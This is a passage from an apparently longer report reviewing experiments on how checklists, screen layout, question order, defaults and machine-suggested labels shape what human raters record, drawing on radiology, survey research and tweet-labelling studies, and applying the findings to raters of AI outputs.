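In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile and Calefato (2004) gave 43 graduate students either a scenario to follow or a checklist, both focused on the same perspective. Both groups performed about equally well, and the students preferred the checklist. A short checklist for each rater might therefore work as well as a detailed procedure.

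A list's organising principle may matter more than its length. *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (Thelin, Andersson and colleagues, 2004) refers to an earlier experiment in which reviewers who worked through the ways people would use the software found more of the faults that matter most to users than checklist reviewers did.

### Radiologists who miss what they are not looking for

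Experiments in radiology are much less reassuring about narrow briefs. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) recounts that 20 of the radiologists missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training who did the same task. More than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, failing to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else.

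Radiologists might notice an unexpected disease even if they miss a gorilla, which they have no professional reason to look for. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested this by asking 50 radiologists to click on every lung nodule in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. When the researchers asked about these afterwards, 33 radiologists (66%) had not seen the mass and 15 (30%) had not seen the swollen nodes.

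The 17 radiologists who saw the mass had no way to record it during the task, because they could only mark nodules. In terms of the four steps, two thirds of the radiologists failed to notice the mass and the rest had no category for it, but without the questions at the end, the data would have shown no breast masses from either group. The true share who missed it may be above 66%, because a direct question can prompt people to say yes. Three of the 17 had just answered "no" to at least one more general question about whether the scan was unusual.

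Experience did not help radiologists notice the mass. Those who saw it had been out of medical school for 12.8 years on average, and those who missed it for 12.1 years. The two groups were also about equally good at finding nodules. Expertise may even narrow attention. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which 83% of medical students, but only 42% of anaesthesiologists, noticed a patient's unexpected head movement in a video of an operation.

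Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists with a list of possible findings to tick: lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blocked lung artery, or no major findings. Only one radiologist missed the mass and three missed the swollen nodes. Nobody reported either condition in a normal scan, so the list did not simply encourage people to tick boxes. But 14 of the 30 ticked pneumonia in the abnormal scan, and some of these may have been false alarms.

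| Share of radiologists who missed the finding | Asked to mark nodules | Given a list that named the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Breast mass | 66% | 3% |
| Swollen lymph nodes | 30% | 10% |

The difference is striking, but the two tasks differed in more than the list. The first group had to click on up to 11 nodules in the last scan, after several similar scans, while the second group only had to tick boxes and worked online instead of in a laboratory. More importantly, neither group was asked an open question such as "What do you see?", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the narrow brief in the first task from that of the reminder in the second.

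A comparison in Hults and colleagues' review suggests that reminding radiologists to look for a particular kind of lesion has a large effect by itself. Neuroradiologists who read brain scans in the routine way missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

Hults and colleagues doubt that most of these medical experiments demonstrate inattentional blindness in the strict sense. Radiologists know that scans can contain incidental findings, so they may pay some attention to them, and anyone who notices one oddity may start looking for more. The cause of a miss may affect the remedy. Training can help people divide their attention, but cognitive ability hardly predicts who will notice something truly unexpected. To catch truly unexpected findings, Hults and colleagues suggest a second review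 by someone with different expectations or a different task. However, Regnell and colleagues' results show that giving reviewers different roles does not guarantee that they will find different things.

### After the first fault

A radiologist who has found one abnormality is less likely to find or report another, an effect called *satisfaction of search*. The name comes from an early theory that people stop looking once they are satisfied. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than fifty years of research on the effect, which also occurs when people search for letters on a screen. *How did I miss that?* distinguishes it from the overlooked breast mass, because in satisfaction of search people usually miss a second target of a type they are looking for.

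Researchers test for satisfaction of search by adding an artificial nodule to a chest X-ray that already shows another abnormality and checking whether radiologists report the original abnormality less often. Early experiments found that they did, but not clearly because they stopped searching too soon. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum measured how long radiologists looked at abnormalities they failed to report. The average was 7.80 seconds with an added nodule and 7.45 seconds without one.

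In a newer experiment, reported in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and Krupinski found that adding a nodule made radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities but no worse at telling abnormal from normal. A reanalysis of the early experiments found the same reluctance, along with a loss of accuracy. Krupinski, Berbaum and Schartz also found the reluctance in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*. When they added nodules, the typical rate of correct reports fell from 0.39 to 0.33 and the rate of false alarms from 0.10 to 0.05.

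The effect has therefore survived, but in recent X-ray studies it looks more like a higher standard for reporting than a failure to see. It is still unclear whether people also stop searching too early. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, had people look for faint faces in photographs of natural scenes and found evidence that they did. The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. In *Great expectations*, two groups with slightly different instructions found both targets about equally often (56% and 53%), but differed significantly once the researchers accounted for how well each group found a single target.

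In *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, Berbaum had radiologists follow a spoken checklist so that they could keep looking at the image. They were just as reluctant to report further abnormalities as they were without it. Berbaum and Caldwell found in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* that computer marks on the images did not remove the effect either. If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, a form that asks for one main error may get poor information about the second, and reminding raters to check every category may not be enough. The instructions may also need to state how sure a rater should be before recording a further fault.

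### Finding a problem or naming it

The software and radiology experiments measured how many faults people found, but a list can also be used to label faults that people would have found without it. In *heuristic evaluation*, a usability method, evaluators inspect a website or program using a short list of design principles, such as keeping users informed about what the system is doing. They usually attach a principle to each problem they report, which makes it look as if the principle led them to the problem even if it didn't.

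Gilbert Cockton and Alan Woolrych examined this assumption in 2001 by separating the discovery of possible problems from their later analysis. They concluded that the principles gave evaluators little help with discovery and that evaluators often attached principles that did not fit. Error records from raters of AI output are ambiguous in the same way, because raters can file a thousand faults under "factual error" without the category having helped anyone notice them. To find out whether it helped, a developer would have to compare raters who see the list before reading with raters who see it only when they classify their findings.

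### When a narrow brief costs attention

Four of the experiments can be compared directly on how inspectors performed outside their brief. In the last one in the table, which Hults and colleagues also review, 37 radiologists read abdominal scans. The researchers told some that the patients were liver donors and others that the patients were kidney donors, but asked everyone to report any region that concerned them.

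| Experiment | Brief | Could people record other findings? | Result outside the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues | One class of fault | Yes | About as many found as with a broad brief |
| Lanubile and Visaggio | One class of fault | Yes | About as many found, but no gain within the brief |
| Williams and colleagues, first group | Mark lung nodules | No | 66% missed the mass, 30% the swollen nodes |
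| Organ donors | Attention drawn to one organ | Yes | No significant difference between the organs |

The radiologists in the donor experiment searched the organ they had been told about more thoroughly, yet found abnormalities in the other organ about as often. The most likely explanation is that focusing on one target does little harm as long as people know that other findings count and have somewhere to record them. Harm is more likely when the instructions mention a single target and the form accepts nothing else.

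Where people need to look probably matters as well. The breast mass lay outside the chest wall, away from the lungs, and radiologists missed it more often than the swollen nodes inside the chest. Software reviewers had to read much of the document to carry out their scenarios. Workload may be a third factor, because marking every nodule is demanding. No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

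AI raters are more like the software reviewers than like the radiologists, because they read text. Someone who reads a chatbot's reply from beginning to end will at least look at every sentence, whereas the radiologists in Williams and colleagues' first group examined less than half of the image on average. But a rater can still look at a fault without noticing it, as radiologists did with the gorilla. Omissions are even harder to notice, because the reply contains nothing to look at.

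The inspectors had relevant training, and most had a limited set of material and one well-defined task. But a rater may judge replies about medicine, law and cooking within the same hour, and nobody has a complete list of the faults in those replies. None of these experiments tested language models.

Researchers can adapt the gorilla method to text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. A developer could hide a similarly unexpected fault in an AI reply and compare raters given an error list with raters given only a blank comment box.

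## Experiments on screen layout and question order

Forms with the same labels and definitions can still differ in how many questions appear on each screen, which question comes first and how much work each answer creates. Researchers have tested these features mainly with raters who label social media posts.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and a tweet could receive both labels. The researchers randomly assigned each rater to one of five layouts for up to 50 tweets, and three raters per layout labelled each tweet.

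In the single-screen layout, raters saw the tweet with three options (hate speech, offensive language, neither) and ticked whatever applied. Two layouts put hate speech and offensive language on separate screens, so raters judged a tweet for one label and then saw it again for the other. In the last two, raters judged their whole batch for one label before judging the same tweets for the other.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
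|---|---|---|
| Single screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Whole batch, hate speech first | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Whole batch, offensive language first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen produced the lowest rates of both labels. Raters who first checked a whole batch for hate speech recorded nearly 600 more cases of it than single-screen raters did, from about 9,000 judgments of the same tweets. Kern and colleagues suspect the single screen is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

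Question order had a smaller effect. Raters usually gave a label more often if they considered it first, but order made no difference to how often they labeled tweets as offensive language in the tweet-by-tweet layouts.

Higher rates are not necessarily better, because there is no agreed truth about which tweets are hateful. An extra label could mark an insult that single-screen raters left unlabeled, or a harmless joke that other raters took too seriously. Kern and colleagues did not find any of the five layouts superior. They recommend documenting the design and collecting labels with several layouts, so that a dataset does not depend on the quirks of one.

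The rates also don't show which of the four steps between a failure and its record the layouts affected. A tweet is short enough to read in full on any screen, so the layout probably changed what raters judged hateful, or bothered to tick, more than what they noticed. With a long chatbot reply, the layout could also affect what they notice.

### What the models learned

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of BERT models on the labels from each layout and tested them on 750 tweets that were not in the training data. BERT is a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a model classifies correctly. Measured against the combined labels from all five layouts, the models' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704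 for hate speech.

These differences are modest. The models trained on single-screen labels did worst at detecting offensive language, even when the test labels were also collected on a single screen, so a mismatch between training and test layouts can't explain their low score. For hate speech, the single-screen models came fourth on balanced accuracy but first on a measure of how well a model ranks hateful tweets above others.

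The predictions themselves differed more clearly. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss' kappa, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The values for raters are based on the most common label for each tweet.

| Agreement on offensive language | Raters' labels | Models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single screen compared with each other layout | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 |
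| The other four layouts compared with one another | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |

Two groups of three raters would disagree somewhat even with identical screens, and the experiment did not measure how much because it never repeated a layout. But the gap between the single screen and the other layouts is wider for the models than for the raters. Training probably averages out individual raters' errors but preserves any effect the layout had on all of them. If so, collecting more labels with the same layout would not remove that effect.

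The choice of test labels also affected scores. Models that detect offensive language scored lower when the test labels came from raters who had judged offensive language in the second half of their session rather than the first. A developer who tests two models on labels collected with different forms could therefore mistake a difference between the forms for a difference between the models.

### Ticking boxes or answering yes or no

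Kern and colleagues offer three explanations for the low rates on the single screen, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Raters may have satisficed by ticking one label when both applied. Seeing the labels side by side may have made raters exaggerate the difference between them (*distinction bias*). The order of the options may also have mattered, since hate speech always came first, and the researchers regret not testing the reverse order. Another useful test would require raters to answer yes or no to each label on a single screen. This would make satisficing harder but keep the labels side by side, so if the rates stayed low, distinction bias would be the more likely cause.

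Survey researchers have often compared tick-all-that-apply lists with yes/no questions about each item. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 comparisons, mostly in web surveys of students at Washington State University. Students ticked an average of 4.1 options on a list but said yes to 5.0 of the same options when asked about each one. They spent about two and a half times as long on the yes/no questions.

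Smyth and colleagues attribute the difference to satisficing on the tick lists. Students who spent longer than average on a list ticked 5.6 options, and the others ticked 3.7, whereas speed made almost no difference to the yes/no answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ticking more boxes takes more time, while yes and no each take one click. Better evidence is that the faster students favoured options near the top of the list in eight of ten questions that appeared in both original and reversed order.

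Neither result shows which format is more accurate. To test this, Lau and Kennedy (2019) of the Pew Research Center asked 4,581 American adults about unpleasant events, such as losing a home to foreclosure, in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*. People are more likely to conceal such an event than to invent one, so the researchers treated higher figures as more accurate. Yes/no questions produced higher figures than a list for all 12 events, by an average of 8 percentage points. For example, 52% said yes when asked whether a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, while 36% ticked that event on a list.

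This assumption doesn't apply to raters. A rater has no reason to be embarrassed about finding an error, and may well report one that isn't there. Asking a yes/no question about every error type would probably increase the number of errors recorded, but only a check against known errors could show how many of the additional errors are real.

The ranking of the events hardly changed between formats, so a developer who only wants to know the most common faults may get a similar answer from either. This is less certain for vague error types such as "unhelpful tone" than for specific ones such as "wrong date". In another Pew experiment, which asked about similarly vague personal traits, 44% ticked "honor and duty are my core values" on a list, but 78% said yes when asked about it separately, which moved it from fourth place to second.

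MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* calls it premature to abandon tick lists, since published differences between tick lists and yes/no questions range from almost nothing to 24%. It suggests that the difference is small when all the yes/no questions appear in one grid and larger when they appear one after another. But it gives the difference for Smyth and colleagues' grids as 0.8%, while their own table implies about seven percentage points, so a grid may work better than MeasuringU's comparison suggests.

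A tick list also makes blanks hard to interpret. Smyth and colleagues note that people leave a box empty because the option does not apply, they are undecided or they overlooked it. An empty "omission" box therefore doesn't show that the rater checked for omissions, whereas a rater who answers "no" at least claims to have considered the question.

### Options at the top and options out of sight

Lau and Kennedy also examined *primacy effects*, the tendency to favour options at the start of a list. On the list of personal traits, 57% ticked whichever trait came first and 42% ticked whichever came last. The first trait had no such advantage when people answered yes or no to each one. However, a list of political traits in the same survey showed almost no primacy effect, and across 40 tick-list questions in Pew's archive the effect averaged 3 percentage points.

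People also choose options less often if they have to scroll to see them. Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources* describes an experiment in which Couper, Tourangeau and colleagues (2004) displayed the same choices in three ways. One group of respondents saw all the options at once, each with a button beside it. Another had to open a drop-down menu, and a third saw five options in a small window and had to scroll for the rest, which made up more than half of the list. The third group tended to choose one of the five visible options, while the other two chose from throughout the list.

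Human Factors International argues that satisficing cannot be the reason, because "none of the above" was about equally popular in all three displays, even though it took more effort to reach in two of them. This argument is not conclusive, because someone who takes the first acceptable option never reaches "none of the above", wherever it is. The alternative explanation is that people think most carefully about the options they see first and find more reasons to choose them.

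Designers of a long error taxonomy should expect fewer records in the categories that raters must scroll to reach. "Other" is usually at the bottom and so is especially likely to be out of sight. Changing the order from rater to rater spreads any advantage of the top positions evenly across categories, but raters can then no longer learn where each box is.

### When each "yes" brings more questions

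Many surveys start with a filter question, such as whether someone bought any clothes last month, and ask for details after a "yes". Respondents learn the pattern and start to say "no" to save time. Kreuter and colleagues (2011) and Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) studied this behaviour, known as *motivated underreporting*.

*Asking follow-up probes for selected responses in survey scales can affect responses* reports a randomized test with a mental health questionnaire of 12 yes/no-type questions. Half of the participants had to answer a further question each time they gave a worrying answer. They gave fewer worrying answers than the other half, and the gap widened over the course of the questionnaire. By the last few questions, participants without follow-ups were about twice as likely to give a worrying answer. The widening gap suggests that people learned that a worrying answer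 would bring another question.

In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) examined how task structure affects hate speech labels. According to slides on the same experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 raters each labelled 20 tweets, and some versions of the task let raters skip a question. When the hate speech question came first, raters who answered "yes" were done with the tweet, while those who answered "no" were then asked whether it contained offensive language. When the offensive language question came first, raters who answered "no" were done, and those who answered "yes" were then asked about hate speech.

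| Version | Quickest answer | Hate speech | Offensive only | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, choose the best category | All equal | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | "Yes, hate speech" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | "No, not offensive" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The rest are tweets with neither label and possibly some "don't know" answers, which half of the versions allowed. In both two-question versions, the quickest answer was more common than its equivalent in the one-question version. Question order, rather than the shortcut, could explain this, because the two changed together. But in Kern and colleagues' tweet-by-tweet layouts, where raters answered both questions regardless of their first answer, reversing the order changed the hate speech rate by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 points here. The shortcut therefore probably mattered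 more than the order, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Forms for marking errors in AI outputs often let raters skip work by declaring an output faultless. Suppose a chatbot reply has six faults, and the rater must give a type, a severity and a written reason for each, at 40 seconds per fault. Recording all six takes four minutes, while declaring the reply faultless takes one click. The temptation to leave faults out grows with their number, so the most faults would go unrecorded in the worst replies, and a poor model would look closer to a good one than it is.

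In surveys, a common remedy is to ask all the filter questions before any follow-ups. A form could likewise let raters mark every fault first and add details afterwards. But raters use the same form for many outputs, so by the second one they know that each mark will mean more work. It may work better to request details for only a random selection of marks, or to have someone else supply them.

Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, cites evidence that written reasons can improve labels, but also that experienced crowdworkers are less willing to write them when they are optional. Beck suggests collecting them in a small trial before the main work. In one of Beck's own experiments, raters corrected fewer machine-suggested values when they had to supply the right value themselves.

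Extra work may not lead raters to report fewer or milder problems if they can't avoid the work by changing their answers. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested an extra step designed to draw on raters' lived experience. The 60 raters who did this step had longer sessions than the 44 who did not, but gave higher average ratings of harm (3.12 against 2.78). They also differed more from one another in how they rated each item.

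### What the rater saw just before

Judgments also depend on the preceding items. Eckman and colleagues showed raters the same middle group of tweets after either a mildly hateful set or a more hateful one. Raters labelled 51% of the middle tweets as hate speech after the milder set, but only 33% after the more hateful one. This is a *contrast effect*, in which something looks less extreme after a more extreme example. The 18-point difference is larger than any the layouts produced in either experiment.

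In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found across three crowdsourced datasets that a poor item could raise or lower the score of the next one. One person who worked on the dataset in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

Beck summarises a follow-up study with Eckman and colleagues, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), in which raters became less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive the further they got. The effect was small, and either tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could explain it. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness caused the weaker results from the whole-batch layouts, in which raters saw every tweet twice.

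A rater who has just read five very bad chatbot replies may not record the faults in a mediocre sixth. Showing different models' outputs in random order keeps this effect from consistently favouring one model, but the judgment of any single output still depends partly on which outputs happened to come before it. Random order also conflicts with *active learning*, in which a program picks the next item for the rater based on what would most improve the model being trained. Beck advises weighing the money active learning saves against the bias its ordering may introduce.

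### Choosing between two outputs

Survey researchers call yes/no questions about each item "forced choice". In AI development, the term usually means that a rater sees two outputs and has to pick the better one. Some forms also offer a tie or "both bad" option. Without one, a failure can go completely unrecorded.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a rater compares two replies. Both miss a dangerous interaction, but one is better written. The rater may notice the omission and consider it serious, but still have to choose the better-written reply. The record then shows a potentially harmful reply as the winner and doesn't mention the interaction.

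Training on such choices does not recover the lost information. A common reward model assigns each reply a score r and assumes that

P(rater prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If both scores fall by ten points, the predicted choice stays the same. The comparison can therefore teach the model which reply is worse, but not that both are unacceptable. Comparisons with a third, safe reply would help, but only if raters see such a reply and prefer it for its safety.

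A "both bad" button would let the rater record the problem. People use such options more when they can see them, as in the survey experiment on little-known laws. But raters who do not want to compare two long replies could also use the button as a shortcut. Beck raises the same concern about "don't know" options, which save raters from choosing a label that doesn't fit but also let them avoid a difficult decision. Beck considers the value of these options unproven. Designers could reduce the temptation by having raters always choose the better reply and then mark each reply as acceptable or not. Marking both replies as bad would then take no fewer steps than marking both as acceptable.

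## Experiments on default answers and machine-suggested labels

Some forms come with an answer already filled in. A severity field may start at a middle value, as in many bug trackers, or a language model may have ticked an error type or highlighted a passage. The rater then reviews an answer instead of producing one. Reviewing can be quicker, and a highlight may point to a fault the rater would have missed. But raters may also accept wrong suggestions, or stop looking for faults the model did not mark.

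### How strongly people stick to defaults

Most research on defaults concerns choices such as organ donation and retirement saving. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets that compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes/no choices. The effect varied widely. It was significant and in the expected direction in 46 datasets and not significant in ten, and in the other two the default lowered uptake.

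These averages may be too high, because large effects are easier to publish. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a wider collection of experiments on nudges, which are small changes in how people encounter a choice. For the category that includes defaults, correcting for missing results cut the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12 or 0.23, depending on the method, and left it unclear whether there was an average effect. However, Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check had suggested that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature.

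Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to treating the average effect as the main finding of such reanalyses. The objection is reasonable, since Maier and colleagues also found that effects differ between experiments. An average over organ donation and pension plans is a poor guide for someone choosing a particular default for an error form.

People may keep a default because they take it as a recommendation (*endorsement*), feel that they already have the option (*endowment*), or want to avoid the effort of changing it (*ease*). Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects for defaults that worked through endorsement or endowment. A rater could well read a prefilled "no errors" as a hint about what the employer expects. Time pressure probably makes raters more likely to keep that answer, since White and colleagues (2021) found in *The Limits of Defaults* that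 default effects grew when people had to decide quickly and nearly vanished when they had longer.

Many of these choices depended on people's preferences, whereas a rater can check an answer against the output. A default is unlikely to make a careful rater miss a glaring fault, but it could easily decide borderline cases.

### A question that names its own answer

The wording of a question can steer raters toward an answer even when no answer is filled in beforehand. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that researchers long used to train and test image recognition. Its makers searched the web for pictures of an object, X, and then asked people, in effect, "Does this image contain X?" Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, also asked people about other possible labels and found that they often accepted several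 for the same picture. Asking only about X therefore inflates agreement with X. Someone looking at a photograph of a desk may say yes to "desk", "screen" or "keyboard", so the dataset will contain whichever label the question named.

Error forms that ask raters to confirm a suggested category have the same weakness. A rater who sees "Factual error?" beside a summary that omits a crucial instruction may say yes, but might have said yes just as readily to "Omission?"

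### Computer marks on medical images

Radiologists often work with software that marks suspicious areas on an image. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested what happens when the software is wrong. Twenty readers used the software's output while examining 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer, and decided whether to recall each patient. Another 19 readers did the same without the software. The researchers chose the cases so that the software gave incorrect output for half of the cancers, an unusually high share.

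Readers with the software detected fewer cancers than readers without it, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark. Readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark like a default answer of "nothing here". The two groups were different people in separate studies, so differences between the readers could explain some of the gap.

Wrong labels can mislead people, just as missing ones can. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

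| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In *The invisible breast cancer*, by contrast, experience did not help radiologists notice an unexpected mass. Experts may be better at rejecting a bad suggestion, which they can compare with what they see, than at noticing something nobody has pointed out.

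False marks can also lead readers to record problems that do not exist. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had produced a false positive, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

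A special trust in machines does not explain all of these effects. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a human colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. Raters who review one another's error records may need as much protection from anchoring as raters who review a machine's.

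### When the suggesting model is also the one on test

Many judgments about text can't be checked independently, the way a biopsy can eventually confirm whether a suspicious area was cancer, so raters' labels become the answer key. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) examines how machine-suggested labels affect that answer key. The study had 350 raters according to the conference version and 410 according to the preprint, which is the source of the other figures here.

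In the main experiment, crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and picked whichever of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt. One group worked unaided. The others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, shown either as a line of text, with or without a note that an AI had written it, or as highlights on the answer options.

Without suggestions, the themes that at least three of the five raters chose overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. With suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. Some themes became much more common. Raters without suggestions found "basing decisions on data" in only four excerpts, the fewest for any reason people gave for their own vaccination decisions. Raters who saw the suggestions as text found it in 19, which tied it for second among those reasons.

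Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against each set of labels using the F1 score. The score is 1 for a perfect match, and it is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few incorrect ones.

| Model on test | Score against unaided raters | Score against raters who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

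Neither model had changed. If a developer asks a model to suggest error labels, has people review them, and then measures the same model against the reviewed labels, the developer will overestimate how well the model agrees with independent raters.

Saving effort cannot explain much of the effect. Raters who saw the suggestions as text still had to find and tick each theme, so agreeing with GPT-4 took no fewer clicks than disagreeing. They also spent 78 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for unaided raters, although they spent some of that time answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

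The suggestions may have anchored raters, or they may have reminded them of themes they had overlooked in a list of 20. If they mainly reminded raters, the assisted labels could be better than the unaided ones, which came from crowdworkers who often disagreed with one another. Community workers had written the list and also labelled the conversations, so comparing the raters' labels with theirs might help to show which effect was stronger. Raters' impressions would not help, because those with suggestions felt that they understood the task better but failed the comprehension checks about as often as the others.

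### Whether a warning helps

An obvious remedy is to warn raters that the machine may be wrong. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* with six analysts who read school principals' improvement plans. The analysts first drew up a list of topics and later used an agreed list to label new plans. When labelling, each analyst worked on some plans unaided, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an explicit instruction to be sceptical of them.

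| | Unaided | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Agreement between analysts (Cohen's kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning made almost no difference to agreement with the model. Analysts worked fastest on the plans with the warning, which hardly suggests they were more careful, but they reached those plans last and may have had more practice by then.

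In the first stage, the two analysts who worked unaided listed 15 topics, the two with the model's suggestions listed 8, and the two with suggestions and a warning listed 11. Seven of those 11 matched topics on the model's list of eight. After discussing all three lists, the analysts agreed on 13 topics, five of which the model had not proposed, including attendance and classroom environment. With only two people per list, the differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that using a model to help write an error taxonomy can narrow it before any rater sees it.

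Stronger warnings may work better. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants searched mammograms with the help of computer-generated marks. Telling them about the drawbacks of relying on the marks had no effect in the first experiment, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance in the second. A third experiment, with rarer targets, gave a similar result. A one-line disclaimer above a suggested error label is closer to the weaker warning.

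### Editing a suggestion without removing it

High agreement between raters, usually taken as a sign of good data, may only show that they all started from the same suggestions. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, looked at which kinds of disagreement disappear when raters see a model's suggestions. In their pilot study, 18 volunteers watched ambiguous surveillance-style videos, marked where each event began and ended, and labelled its type and whether it was normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with segments that a model had already marked.

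Suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds and made raters agree more about when events started and, especially, ended. The variety of labels hardly changed. Raters kept only 24% of the suggested segments exactly as they were and changed the label of about half, but they deleted none.

This result is more reassuring for labels than for detection, because people changed the suggested labels and durations but never concluded that there was no event worth marking. A rater using an error form would be doing the same if they changed "major factual error" to "minor style problem" when the passage was fine. However, the number of segments per video varied more between raters with suggestions than without them.

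Labels made with suggestions also matched the group's consensus about as well as labels made without them. This is weak evidence that the suggestions did no harm, because the consensus for each video included labels from people who had seen the suggestions.

### Which errors reviewers catch

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), used a task with correct answers. The paper drew on *dependent verification*, a practice in survey research in which one person checks the code that another has given to an answer. It took four principles from earlier work on why checkers let errors through. People try to save mental effort, so they accept suggestions without fully examining them. They rely on rules of thumb, such as a first impression of how good the suggestions are. Liking or trusting the source can override their reasoning. They also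 expect a system to behave logically, so they assume there is a good reason for an odd suggestion.

Beck and colleagues tested predictions from the first three by asking 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a suggestion such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." A scope is a category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity. The researchers wrote the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. The results come from the last seven of ten tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

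| Error in the suggestion | Share of raters who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number for a different year or scope | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the definitions | 31% |

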